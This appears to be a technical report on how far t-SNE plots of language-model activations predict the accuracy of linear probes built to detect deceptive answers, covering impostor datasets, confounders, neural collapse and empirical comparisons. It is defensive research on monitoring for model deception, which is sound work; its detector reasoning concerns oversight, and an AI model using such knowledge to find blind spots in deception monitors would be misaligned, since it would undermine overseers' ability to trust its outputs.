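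These guarantees concern the early phase, but papers print the final map. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) studied the maps that minimize the cost function, which the later steps try to reach. If all distances in the data are equal, every such map puts all points in one place. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly equidistant, so when they all share one fixed bandwidth, the map that minimizes the cost squeezes them into a tiny ball.

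Li and Mossel then removed a band around the sphere's equator, leaving two separate caps. Their collapse theorem still applies, but the result for Gaussian clouds suggests that t-SNE should separate the caps. Both can be true if the tiny ball in the collapse theorem contains two even smaller clusters. When they ran t-SNE on 1,000 points in 20 dimensions, the caps formed two disjoint clusters, but colouring the points by another coordinate showed that its values were mixed within each cluster. At the standard perplexity of 30, the bandwidths shrink until small differences in distance matter, so the collapse is much weaker than with a fixed bandwidth. If activations behave similarly, a plot's division into two groups is more trustworthy than the arrangement of points within either group.

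Some loss is unavoidable with any method. Verma's *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* gives a counting argument that a map which always keeps k clusters apart by a fraction ρ of its width needs at least log k / log(1/ρ) dimensions. For two classes and a gap of 1%, the minimum is 0.15, so a two-dimensional plot easily meets this requirement, and the problems with reading it come from t-SNE itself.

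### Different data with the same map

In the opposite direction, Bergam and colleagues examined what a map with clear clusters implies about the data. Their main result rests on the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. To see why, write D for a squared distance. After the addition, each Gaussian term becomes

exp(−(D + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) · exp(−D/2σ²)

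For a given point i, the factor exp(−C/2σ²) appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities and their entropy stay the same, so the perplexity search finds the same bandwidth, and every pᵢⱼ is unchanged. The cost function and its gradient depend on the data only through the pᵢⱼ, so two runs from the same starting positions take identical steps and produce identical maps.

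Multiplying all distances by a constant changes nothing either, because the bandwidths grow or shrink in proportion. Verma combines the two operations in a small example with three points whose squared distances are 5, 10 and 10. Adding 10,000 to each and dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010. The three points are now almost equidistant, but t-SNE treats them exactly as before.

Points with the enlarged distances always exist. Bergam and colleagues prove this with a classical theorem about which tables of distances are geometrically possible, but one can also build the points directly by giving each answer its own extra coordinate, which is √(C/2) for that answer and 0 for every other answer. Any two answers then differ by √(C/2) in each of the two coordinates added for them, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

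Suppose that all squared distances within two classes are 1 and all those between them are 100. Adding C has the following effect:

| C | Distance within a class | Distance between classes | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 100.5 | 0.005 |

All four data sets produce the same t-SNE map. Theorem 3 of Bergam and colleagues generalizes this. For any data set with a well-defined silhouette score, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" data set whose silhouette score is ε times the original and which has exactly the same possible maps at every perplexity. (A possible map is one where the gradient is zero, so the algorithm could stop there.) Corollary 4 covers the most extreme case, a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 for two equal classes. For every value strictly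 between 0 and 1, some data set has that value as its silhouette score and this map as its best possible map.

An impostor data set built for real measurements of 2,638 cells in 50 dimensions gave a t-SNE plot essentially indistinguishable from the original's, though the clusters in the impostor data were far less separated. Running PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact equality, because the extra coordinates affect which directions PCA keeps. In tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds, data sets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots after PCA. UMAP also produced similar clusters for the cell data and the impostor, but in different positions.

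These results don't contradict Linderman and Steinerberger, who wrote that if a map made with a large α shows k clusters, the data contain exactly k clusters. Both theorems are correct, but the two papers define a cluster differently. Linderman and Steinerberger assume clustered data from the outset and define a cluster by its affinities, not by its distances. An impostor has the same affinities as the original, so it counts as equally well clustered under their definition.

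### What an impostor leaves intact

Bergam and colleagues do not discuss detectors, but their construction shows that weak metric separation does not imply a weak detector. If a linear probe on the original activations gives all the extra coordinates a weight of 0, every answer keeps the same score. The ranking and the AUROC on this sample therefore do not change, while the silhouette score falls towards 0 as C grows. In the table, a score equal to the coordinate that distinguishes the two classes has an AUROC of 1 in every row. The construction also shows that the width of a gap on the map does not measure metric separation.

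Adding the same constant to all squared distances also preserves their order, so each answer keeps the same nearest neighbours and neighbourhood purity stays the same. In the last row of the table, where the distances differ by only half a percent, every answer is still closer to all members of its own class than to any member of the other. The theorem thus undermines any interpretation of the gap's size, but it doesn't show that t-SNE created the label-pure neighbourhoods. Bergam and colleagues point out that the impostor keeps the order of neighbours, yet they describe clustered plots of such data as false positives. That description fits if a cluster means a group with a large silhouette score, but it is too harsh if the question is whether honest and deceptive answers have different neighbours.

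This reasoning applies only to the plotted sample. The construction doesn't define the extra coordinates for a new answer, so it implies nothing about held-out AUROC. The reasoning also depends on the probe ignoring the extra coordinates. A probe that could use them could overfit completely, because each training answer has a coordinate that no other answer shares.

Real activations can come close to this construction if they contain independent noise in thousands of directions. The noise vectors of two answers are then nearly perpendicular and of similar length, so they add nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance may be useful here because it filters out such noise. This is an advantage over the silhouette score, which such noise pushes towards 0 even when a good detector exists. But the amount added still varies between pairs.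 When this variation exceeds the difference between the classes, it scrambles the order of neighbours, and the t-SNE map can also fail to separate the classes.

### Nearly equal distances with different maps

Nearly identical data sets can also produce very different t-SNE maps. Theorem 5 of Bergam and colleagues shows that for any two maps t-SNE could produce from n points, there are two data sets, one for each map, whose corresponding squared distances differ by as small a percentage as one likes. The proof starts with data sets that produce the two maps, again adds a large constant to their squared distances, and rescales. This makes the points in each set almost equidistant, so the two sets are almost the same. In a demonstration with 200 equidistant points, changes of at most 1% led to strikingly different plots.

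This is less serious than it sounds, because when all distances are nearly equal, a 1% change can exceed the whole difference between a near neighbour and a distant one. In the last row of the table, such a change could turn the two classes into any other two groups of the same size. The data sets in the theorem can therefore have entirely different neighbours, in which case their maps should differ.

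The instability still matters if the small differences are noise. Bergam and colleagues note that the points in many high-dimensional data sets are nearly equidistant. Researchers can check this in their activations by comparing the largest distance between two answers with the smallest. If the ratio is close to 1, they should test whether the neighbours stay the same after a harmless change, such as rewording the questions, before they interpret the plot.

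### One added point

Adding a single point to a dataset can hide two clusters in its t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clouds clearly. They then added one point at the mean of the 400, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. A PCA plot of the same data still showed both, with the new point between them. The added point had the same effect on t-SNE with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

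This happens because points in high-dimensional clouds like these are closer to the mean than to each other. If the clouds have variance 1 in each direction, two ordinary points are about √4,000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is only about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the mean. The added point, at the mean, therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. A rough calculation for perplexity 30 suggests that about half of each point's neighbour probability goes to the added point and the rest is spread almost evenly over the other 399, whichever cloud they belong to, so hardly any of the attraction that would hold each class together remains.

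At perplexity 1, all the probability goes to the nearest neighbour. Theorem 7 compares a data set in which all points are equidistant with another in which two classes have a silhouette score of 0.42. Once a point is added at the mean of each data set, the two have identical affinities at this perplexity, so they cannot be told apart from their t-SNE maps.

None of this affects a detector, because the other 400 points keep their coordinates and a linear probe gives them the same scores. The example is a proven reason not to abandon a detector just because its t-SNE plot shows no clusters. Even the neighbourhoods are mostly intact in this case, since each point's former nearest neighbour is now its second-nearest.

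Ordinary sampling from such clouds would almost never produce a point at the exact mean, but a researcher could add one by accident, for instance by including the average activation in the data to mark it on the plot. Bergam and colleagues also tested real text, using 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They added 220 artificial points, each an average of articles from different parts of the data, and this roughly halved the articles' silhouette score on the map. They chose these points to do damage, so the result is a worst case and not an estimate of how often t-SNE fails. A single point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably.

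### Outliers

Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles did much less harm than adding the 220 averages, and the topics stayed as clear as before. They stayed clear because the plot doesn't show how far away the outliers are. Bergam and colleagues measure a point's remoteness as the width of the widest empty strip that separates it from all the other points, divided by the diameter of those points, or by 1 if that is larger. They prove (Theorem 9) that this ratio is at most about 3.27 on any finished t-SNE map with many points, no matter how extreme the outlier is in the data.

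The proof compares the attraction and repulsion on the remote point. The point's affinities in the data sum to at least 1/(2n) at any distance, but its affinities on the map shrink as it moves away. Beyond a certain distance the attraction must exceed the repulsion, and the point moves back inwards. In the paper's experiments, the number was well below the bound, rarely exceeding 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points. PCA roughly preserved the number from the original data.

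The real-data example uses 5,050 financial transactions with 30 variables each, of which 50 are fraudulent. Each fraud lies outside the mass of regular transactions, in the sense that a flat boundary can separate it from all of them. This doesn't imply that a single linear probe would catch the frauds, since each may need its own boundary. The t-SNE plot mixes the frauds with the regular transactions, whereas the PCA plot keeps most of them apart. The separation criterion also becomes weak in very many dimensions. In a set of 2,000 answers whose activations have thousands of coordinates, almost any answer would meet it, whether honest or not.

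The example is still relevant to detectors because deception or harmful requests may be just as rare in actual use. Kumar's two classes are equal in size, but if a researcher plotted 5,000 honest answers and 50 deceptive ones, t-SNE could scatter the deceptive answers among the honest ones even if they were far from them in activation space. Their rarity wouldn't change the expected AUROC, although an estimate from only 50 deceptive answers would be less precise.

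## Constructed cases in which the plot and the detector disagree

Nobody knows in advance what a t-SNE plot of real activations should show. Researchers who construct their own data can calculate the distances, the nearest neighbours and the best possible detector beforehand, and then find the step at which the plot and the detector start to disagree. Experiments on real networks suggest that similar cases occur in practice.

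### A mixed plot and a nearly perfect probe

Suppose each activation has 100 coordinates. In 99 of them, honest and deceptive answers follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the remaining coordinate, each class has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the class means are 0.6 apart.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give a formula that covers this case. If two Gaussian classes have the same covariance matrix Σ (the table of variances and covariances of the coordinates) and their means differ by the vector Δ, the best linear score has

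AUROC = Φ(s/√2), with s² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

Here s is the Mahalanobis distance, the gap between the classes relative to the spread along each direction. In the example s = 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the AUROC is about 0.99999, which means the detector ranks about one pair in 90,000 wrongly. Hai and Li also prove that no nonlinear detector can do better on such data.

The 99 uninformative coordinates each add 2 on average to the squared distance between two answers, for a total of 198 with a standard deviation of √(99 × 8) ≈ 28. A difference in class adds 0.6² = 0.36, about one-eightieth of that standard deviation. With 1,000 answers per class, roughly 51% of an answer's 30 nearest neighbours would share its label, compared with 50% by chance, and the silhouette score would be about 0.001. Since t-SNE uses only distances, its plot would show one cloud with the colours mixed.

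Dividing every coordinate by its within-class standard deviation would raise the 0.36 to 36, which is more than one standard deviation of the squared distances, so clusters might then appear. The best linear probe would have the same AUROC before and after, because its weights can be rescaled to compensate.

Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2017), in *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design*, sampled two classes from two parallel planes in ten dimensions, with the planes closer together than neighbouring points within a plane. A linear classifier classified 100% of the test cases correctly, but the t-SNE plot showed no clear separation. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached only 51.20% accuracy, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 54.94%. Someone judging by the plot would have predicted the nearest-neighbour classifier's poor result but not the linear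 classifier's perfect one.

A mixed plot doesn't show that the classes are indistinguishable, even when a classifier also performs badly. On Madelon, an artificial data set in which only 20 of the 500 features are informative, Rauber and colleagues got a mixed plot and a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 54.94%. When they kept only the 20 features that best distinguished the classes in the training data, the classes separated in the plot and the accuracy rose to 88.62%.

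The usual PCA reduction to 30 or 50 components before t-SNE would discard the informative coordinate in the 100-dimensional example, because PCA ranks directions by variance. That coordinate has a total variance of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, while each of the others has a variance of 1, so it ranks last among the 100 components, with 0.1% of the total variance.

A property that a trained network computes perfectly can also explain little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, one simple and one complicated, without errors on held-out data. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one about 5%. The top principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and no visible trace of the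 complicated one, although the network's final step classifies both from this layer with a linear rule. The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and it narrowed when the network was trained on the complicated feature first. If deception is a complicated property for a language model, it may also explain little of the variance.

### Why a probe needs enough examples

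A probe can find the informative coordinate because it uses the labels and accounts for the spread in each direction. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, so a small but consistent difference between the classes gets a large weight. Linear discriminant analysis estimates these weights by putting the training data's means and covariances into the formula. With 1,200 training answers, the number in Kumar's study, a standard approximation puts the method's AUROC on new answers above 0.9999. With 120 training answers, the approximation gives roughly 0.95, and with fewer answers than coordinates the method breaks down unless one adds a penalty or a similar constraint.

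The mass-mean probe ignores how much each coordinate varies. In the example, 99 of its weights should be zero, but with 1,200 training answers each is typically off by about 0.06. Those coordinates vary ten times as much as the informative one, so the errors add enough noise to lower the AUROC to about 0.67. The probe would need around 60,000 answers per class to reach 0.999. A weak AUROC can therefore reflect the type of probe or the size of the sample. Hai and Li recommend calling a null result from too small a sample "underpowered" rather than treating it as evidence of absence.

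*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares probes on full activations with probes on the first 64 principal components. The AUROC hardly changed, but this is limited evidence that low-variance directions contribute little, because the comparison uses mass-mean probes, which could miss a low-variance signal even with access to every component. Logistic regression might have found such a signal in the full activations, but the study runs it only on the same 64 components. Kumar's results are better evidence that the extreme case is uncommon, since ten components were enough for a nearly perfect probe.

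Less extreme cases occur in language models. In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) found that t-SNE showed no clusters in some activations of BERT, an early language model, even though a probe (a small neural network) classified the sentences from those activations with high accuracy. They recommend running a probe before looking for clusters.

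### One class in several islands

A plot can also make an easy problem look hard when a class falls into several groups. Suppose 2,000 answers cover ten topics, with 100 honest and 100 deceptive answers on each. Any two topics lie 10 units apart in activation space. On every topic, the deceptive answers differ from the honest ones by 1 unit in the same direction, which is perpendicular to all the differences between topics. The spread within each group of 100 is negligible.

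A linear probe along the shared direction has an AUROC of 1, and it would also work on an eleventh topic if the shift were the same there. At perplexity 30, every answer's 90 nearest neighbours belong to its own group, so the usual fast version of t-SNE produces 20 separate clusters, ten in each colour. A random initialisation can scatter these clusters across the plot.

The silhouette score makes the classes look badly mixed. An answer's average distance is about 9.01 to its own class, because nine-tenths of that class concerns other topics, and about 9.14 to the other class. The silhouette score is therefore about 0.015, even though neighbourhood purity is 1. Rauber and colleagues warn of this problem in two-dimensional maps and score their own plots by neighbourhood purity instead.

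Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019), in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, give a milder example in which one class forms a single group and the other forms two. Grouping the points by class gives a silhouette score of 0.608, and grouping them by the three visible clusters gives 0.746. In their data from wrist-worn motion sensors, the score by class is −0.035, but one of the two groups for walking downstairs overlaps with walking upstairs, so the classification is probably hard as well. A reader can't tell from a low silhouette score alone whether a class is split into separate groups or overlaps with the other class.

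A class sometimes forms separate islands in a t-SNE plot because of how somebody defined it. Zhang and colleagues plotted measurements from 310 orthopaedic patients, and t-SNE split the "abnormal" class into two dense regions. That class combines disc hernia and spondylolisthesis (a slipped vertebra). A "deceptive" class that combines invented facts, omissions and flattery could plausibly split in the same way.

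Image networks produce such islands even when the class has a single name. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) plots the activations of the image network ResNet50 for small pictures of clothing and accessories. The bags were already fairly distinct from the other classes by layer 17, but they formed two widely separated clusters up to layer 49. In later layers the split weakened or disappeared. Hoyt and Owen point out that training didn't reward the network for distinguishing two kinds of bag. A change in the number of islands between layers therefore doesn't by itself mean that a detector has become better or worse.

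*iGAiVA* (2024) reports a similar mismatch for requests to an IT help desk. One category formed many small t-SNE clusters and another was widely scattered, but a classifier did fairly well on both. A classifier can still recognize a category split into small clusters if each cluster contains mostly one category. The scattered category is harder to explain this way, and the paper suggests the classifier had learned features that the plot doesn't show.

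A linear probe can fail on data with islands if the difference between the classes changes from one island to the next. With only two topics, if deception shifts the activations in opposite directions, every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, while a nearest-neighbour detector makes no errors. This arrangement is an exception to Bhattacharya and colleagues' assumption that classes which form clusters are linearly separable. When a linear probe fails on data with clean islands, a nonlinear detector is worth trying.

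### Separate clusters from random labels

If a network has memorised the labels, a plot of its activations can show perfect clusters even when no detector could work on new data. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors trained image networks on randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the training labels without error but did no better than guessing on new images, as Doimo (2025) recounts in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*.

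Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, continued to train networks after they had stopped making errors on the training data. In the last layer, the activations of each class contracted towards their mean, and the spread within classes became very small relative to the distances between classes, a pattern called neural collapse.

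*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) describes an experiment that replaced every correct label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Large enough networks still reached zero training error, and their activations collapsed into maximally separated groups.

On the training set, each image's nearest neighbours share its random label, the silhouette score is close to 1, and a t-SNE plot would accurately show compact clusters with little mixing of labels. But a new image's random label is independent of its activation, so any detector for that label has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on new images.

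The same gap can appear, though smaller, when the labels are correct. In the 2021 study, ResNet18 networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs) both collapsed on their training sets, but the first classified 99.60% of new images correctly and the second only 78.42%. Plots of the two training sets would both show ten tight clusters and would not indicate which network would do better on new images.

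*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the same kind of network collapses on CIFAR-10's training images but not on its test images. A plot of held-out activations would therefore show less distinct clusters. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes a variation in which each of the ten classes is split at random between two labels. Late in training, the activations formed 20 clusters, so the network had separated one half of the cats from the other, for example, even though there was no real difference between the halves.

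These experiments all used image classifiers, but they also qualify the main argument for t-SNE plots, that the algorithm doesn't use the labels. The labels can still influence the plot if the network that produced the activations was trained on them. This can happen when researchers fine-tune the language model on the labelled examples, or when the detector is itself a neural network and they plot one of its inner layers. If the plotted points are the training examples, the clusters may show only that training succeeded. Kumar's data doesn't have this problem, because Kumar didn't train the language model on the honest and deceptive labels.

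Class labels can also affect a plot through the choice of points. Bhattacharya and colleagues took BERT activations of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. Their classifier told the two classes apart with only 58% accuracy, and the activations formed no visible clusters by class. They found the two sentences from opposite classes that were farthest apart, then kept the sentences in each class that were closest to their own class's member of that pair or farthest from the other member. When they ran t-SNE on this selected half, the classes formed clusters. A researcher who removes "unclear" answers before drawing a plot might unintentionally get a similar result.

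The same paper claims that clear clusters cannot occur alongside low classifier accuracy if the classifier is properly optimised. This is roughly right for the points in the plot, since a nearest-neighbour rule could use the clusters to classify them. It is wrong for new data, as the networks with memorised labels show.

### Clusters and AUROC that follow a confounder

In the examples so far, held-out AUROC corrects the impression given by the plot. It is nearly 1 for the low-variance coordinate and exactly 1 for the ten topics, although both plots look unpromising. For the memorised labels, it is about 0.5. However, held-out AUROC does not reveal a flaw that the held-out data share with the training data.

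Suppose every deceptive example comes from role-play and every honest one from questions about encyclopaedia facts. All coordinates have a within-class standard deviation of 1. Role-play shifts the activation by 6 along one direction, and deception shifts it by 1 along a perpendicular direction. The role-play shift is large enough for t-SNE to show two clusters. With plenty of training data, the best linear probe gives the role-play direction six times the weight of the deception direction.

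Randomly setting aside some of these examples for testing doesn't reveal the problem, because deception and role-play still coincide in the test set. Colouring the t-SNE plot by source instead of honesty doesn't help either, since the two colourings are identical. Nor can one put a whole source into the test set, because each source contains only one class. The researcher has to collect honest role-play and deceptive answers to encyclopaedia questions. The same probe, without retraining, then gives these results:

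| Deceptive test answers | Honest test answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Encyclopaedia | 0.99999 |
| Role-play | Role-play | 0.55 |
| Encyclopaedia | Encyclopaedia | 0.55 |
| Encyclopaedia | Role-play | 0.00002 |

When both classes come from the same source, the large role-play shift cancels out. Only the deception shift is left, and the probe gives it little weight, so the ranking is barely better than chance. In the last row, the probe ranks honest role-play above deceptive encyclopaedia answers almost every time. A test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of answer would give an AUROC of about 0.52. A t-SNE plot of the role-play answers alone would show a single cloud with the two colours mixed.

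Real data sets contain such confounders. Bhattacharya and colleagues studied complexity using English sentences whose average length was 24.84 for complex sentences and 13.95 for simple ones. They acknowledge that a probe for complexity might only be measuring length. Comparing complex and simple sentences of equal length would control for this, just as comparing true and false answers under the same deceptive prompt would control for the prompt in Kumar's probe.

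An easier check is to train a classifier on the text instead of the model's activations. Bhattacharya and colleagues used TF-IDF, which represents a sentence by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. For ambiguity, their BERT probe beat the 50% expected from guessing, but TF-IDF did about as well. Words such as "man" and "woman" were among the strongest signs that a sentence was unambiguous. For complexity, the BERT probe consistently did better than TF-IDF, so word choice alone is an unlikely explanation. A classifier given only the sentence length would test the length confounder more directly.

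If a text-only classifier matches the probe's AUROC, that AUROC is no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond what the text shows. The match doesn't prove that the probe relies on the same words, and a real property can also affect the wording.

Activations can contain information about deception even when a probe has a low AUROC within one source. In the role-play example, a new probe trained on both honest and deceptive role-play would put all its weight on the deception direction and reach an AUROC of Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76. The original probe scored 0.55 on the same kind of answers because role-play was easier to detect than deception in its training data.

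## Studies that compare the plot with classifier accuracy

The constructed cases show that a t-SNE plot and a detector can disagree, but not how often they do so on data that wasn't designed to produce disagreement. A few studies have compared plots with classifiers on existing data sets or examined why expected clusters fail to appear. The studies that test classifiers report accuracy, not AUROC, and no study in either group covers deception or a current language model. The data are mostly hand-designed features, activations of image networks, and activations of language models from around 2019. Even so, the results are more favorable to t-SNE plots than the counterexamples might suggest, at least when the plot shows clear separation.

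### Where the plot predicted the accuracy

The 2017 study by Rauber and colleagues provides the best support for using the plot to predict classifier accuracy. They held back a third of each data set for testing and drew separate t-SNE maps of the training and test parts. They used the training map to predict how well a classifier would do on the test part. They then trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine (which here can draw curved boundaries) and a random forest, choosing the settings by cross-validation on the training data alone. They measured visual separation by neighbourhood purity on the map, using each point's six nearest neighbours.

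Besides the artificial Madelon data, they used 753 images of benign and malignant skin lesions (Melanoma), 1,000 photographs in ten classes (Corel), and 9,568 microscope images of impurities and six kinds of intestinal parasite (Parasites). The table gives their results as percentages. The two chance columns are calculated from the class sizes.

| Data | Purity on the test map | Purity with shuffled labels | Best reported test accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the largest class |
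|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon, all 500 features | 51 | 50 | 66 | 50 |
| Madelon, 20 features | 74 | 50 | 89 | 50 |
| Melanoma, all 369 features | 62 | 54 | 78 | 64 |
| Melanoma, 20 features | 63 | 54 | 78 | 64 |
| Corel, all 150 features | 83 | 10 | 92 | 10 |
| Corel, 10 features | 22 | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Parasites, all images | 68 | 40 | 93 | 60 |
| Parasites, without impurities | 82 | 25 | 95 | 39 |

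The eight rows rank in nearly the same order by purity as by accuracy once chance is subtracted from both. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the three kinds of classifier work very differently and two of them don't classify by nearest neighbours.

The maps also predicted where classifiers would make errors. On the Corel map, four of the ten classes overlapped, and many of the random forest's mistakes were in that area. The row with ten features comes from a test in which Rauber and colleagues kept only the features that best distinguish dinosaur drawings from the other classes. The dinosaurs then formed a clearly separate group, while the other nine classes mixed. A classifier for dinosaurs against the rest misclassified only one test image, which was also out of place on the map.

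On the Melanoma data, using the training labels to help choose 20 features raised purity on the training map from 65% to 72%, but purity on the held-out test map stayed at 62–63%. The support vector machine did slightly worse with these features and the nearest-neighbour classifier slightly better. Someone who saw only the training map would have expected a clearer improvement.

Rauber and colleagues concede that their maps failed to predict classifier accuracy in two cases, the constructed example of the two parallel planes and the real Parasites data. On the Parasites map, the impurities spread over almost the whole area, yet the support vector machine reached 93% accuracy. The nearest-neighbour classifier reached only 82%, so the map was a better guide to the accuracy of this classifier, which relies on distances. Removing the impurities raised the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy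 by seven percentage points and the support vector machine's by only two.

Rauber and colleagues conclude that good visual separation is much stronger evidence of high accuracy than poor separation is of low accuracy. However, they report only four data sets, and the eight rows are not independent because half are altered versions of the other half. They also tested other data sets but left them out for lack of space.

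### Labels spread across the map

*Linking data separation, visual separation, and classifier performance using pseudo-labeling* (Benato, Falcão and Telea, 2023) argues for a stronger link, claiming that classes well separated in activation space give a well-separated map, which in turn leads to an accurate classifier. Falcão and Telea also co-wrote the 2017 study, so the two studies are not independent support for using plots to judge a classifier.

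Benato and colleagues used five sets of parasite images: larvae, eggs, cysts, and the eggs and cysts again with impurities removed. They split each set into 1% labelled training images (between 17 and 95 images), 69% unlabelled training images and 30% test images. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, in several ways and used t-SNE to reduce its 512 activations per image to a two-dimensional map. An algorithm spread the known labels from point to point across the map. They then trained a second network, VGG-16, on the images with these spread labels.

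They measured visual separation by how often the spread labels were correct, and no human judged the maps. This is sensible for their purpose of labeling images automatically, but it measures how well an algorithm can use the map, not how clear the map looks to a reader.

Besides accuracy they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

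The correction matters here because 87% of the larvae images show impurities. A classifier that labelled every image "impurity" would have an accuracy of 0.87 and a kappa of 0. The table gives accuracy, with kappa in brackets, for the version of ResNet-18 whose map had the highest kappa in each case.

| Images | Labels spread on the map | VGG-16 trained on the spread labels | VGG-16 trained on the 1% alone |
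|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, no impurities | 0.95 (0.94) | 0.96 (0.95) | 0.81 (0.78) |
| Larvae | 0.96 (0.82) | 0.96 (0.81) | 0.93 (0.61) |
| Eggs | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.81 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.74) |
| Cysts, no impurities | 0.71 (0.62) | 0.86 (0.77) | 0.76 (0.65) |
| Cysts | 0.71 (0.51) | 0.74 (0.57) | 0.85 (0.75) |

The kappas in the first two columns of results have a rank correlation of 0.9. A high correlation was almost guaranteed, because VGG-16 learned from labels that the map produced, and more wrong labels would make it perform worse. The last column is a fairer test, because that classifier never used the map. Its kappa has a rank correlation of only 0.1 with the map's. Five data sets are too few for either correlation to mean much, and VGG-16 works from the images, not the plotted activations. Still, the network trained on 95 labelled cyst images reached an accuracy of 0.85 on the data set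 whose map mixed the classes most.

Benato and colleagues also measured separation in activation space indirectly, by training two classifiers on the activations and taking high accuracy as a sign that the classes were far apart. In this report's terms, what they called data separation was discriminative power, so the study can't show how metric separation relates to accuracy. In the best setting for each data set, the linear classifier was more accurate than the distance-based one, with accuracies of 0.72 and 0.61 for the cysts with impurities. The activations held information that a flat boundary could use but that distances only partly reflected, as with the impurities in the 2017 study.

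### Is a clean plot with a bad classifier impossible?

In 2022, Bhattacharya and colleagues compared t-SNE plots with classifier accuracy on language models, though only on BERT and GPT-2, whose activations have 768 coordinates. They described two one-way implications: clear clusters imply high accuracy, and high accuracy implies that the activations represent the property, provided the classifier isn't relying on surface features of the text.

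Their plots include cases of clear clusters with high accuracy, no clusters with high accuracy, and no clusters with low accuracy. They say the fourth combination, clear clusters with low accuracy, can't occur if the classifier is properly optimised. This claim can only apply to clusters that match the labels, because one of their plots shows two distinct clusters that don't correspond to the two classes.

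For the plotted points, the claim is essentially correct, and neighbourhood purity shows why. For each answer i, take its k nearest neighbours in activation space, leave out i itself, and let πᵢ be the share of them with the same label as i. Let P be the average of πᵢ over all answers. Now classify each answer by a majority vote of its neighbours. The vote can go wrong only if at least half of the neighbours carry the other label, so that πᵢ is at most 1/2. Each such answer is at least 1/2 short of perfect purity. The average shortfall is 1 − P, so

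share of errors ≤ 2(1 − P)

With a purity of 0.95, the vote misclassifies at most 10% of the answers.

A similar argument gives a lower limit for AUROC. Score each answer by the share of its neighbours that are deceptive. A deceptive answer i then scores πᵢ, and an honest answer j scores 1 − πⱼ. The pair is tied or in the wrong order only if the two shortfalls, 1 − πᵢ and 1 − πⱼ, add up to 1 or more. If the classes are equal in size, the average sum over all pairs is 2(1 − P), so at most that share of pairs can be tied or wrong, and

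AUROC ≥ 2P − 1

A purity of 0.95 therefore guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.90 on these points. The true AUROC is often higher, because a vote can be right without being unanimous. If every answer had four of its six neighbours in its own class, purity would be 0.67 but every vote would be correct. This is probably part of the reason accuracy is above purity in every row of the 2017 results.

The argument is about neighbours in activation space, which may differ from the neighbours a reader sees on the plot. Mapping can therefore change the purity, as it did slightly for van der Maaten and Hinton's digits. Computing P directly from the activations avoids this problem.

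### From the plotted points to new ones

The vote for each answer excludes that answer's own label, so it is a form of cross-validation. Its error rate fairly estimates the error on a new answer only if the new answer relates to the plotted answers as they relate to one another. This condition can fail in several ways.

The labels may have shaped the activations. This happened in networks that memorised random labels, where clear clusters occurred alongside poor classifier accuracy on new data, a supposedly impossible combination. The labels may also have affected which points were plotted. Bhattacharya and colleagues, for example, produced clusters by discarding half of their sentences.

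Near-copies can also inflate purity, though less obviously. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each question and all ten get the same label. Each answer then has nine near-copies with its own label, so purity is high even if the activations encode only the question. The neighbour vote would then fail on a new question. Researchers can avoid this problem by excluding answers to the same question when counting neighbours, or by putting whole questions into the held-out set.

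The new answers may come from a different source, and high purity is no better than a high held-out AUROC at ruling out a confounder.

None of these problems arises when a researcher records activations from a model that never saw the labels, plots all the answers or a random sample, keeps related answers apart, and wants to detect the same property in answers from the same source. Large groups of a single colour are then good evidence that at least a nearest-neighbour detector will work.

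### Clusters that t-SNE fails to show

Inferring poor discriminative power from a plot without clusters is unreliable even before the plot is compared with a classifier, because t-SNE can miss clusters that exist in the data. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents five data sets where this happens. The smallest has 58,000 space shuttle measurements with 9 features each, and the largest has 11 million simulated particle collisions. The others come from engines, forest radar and single cells.

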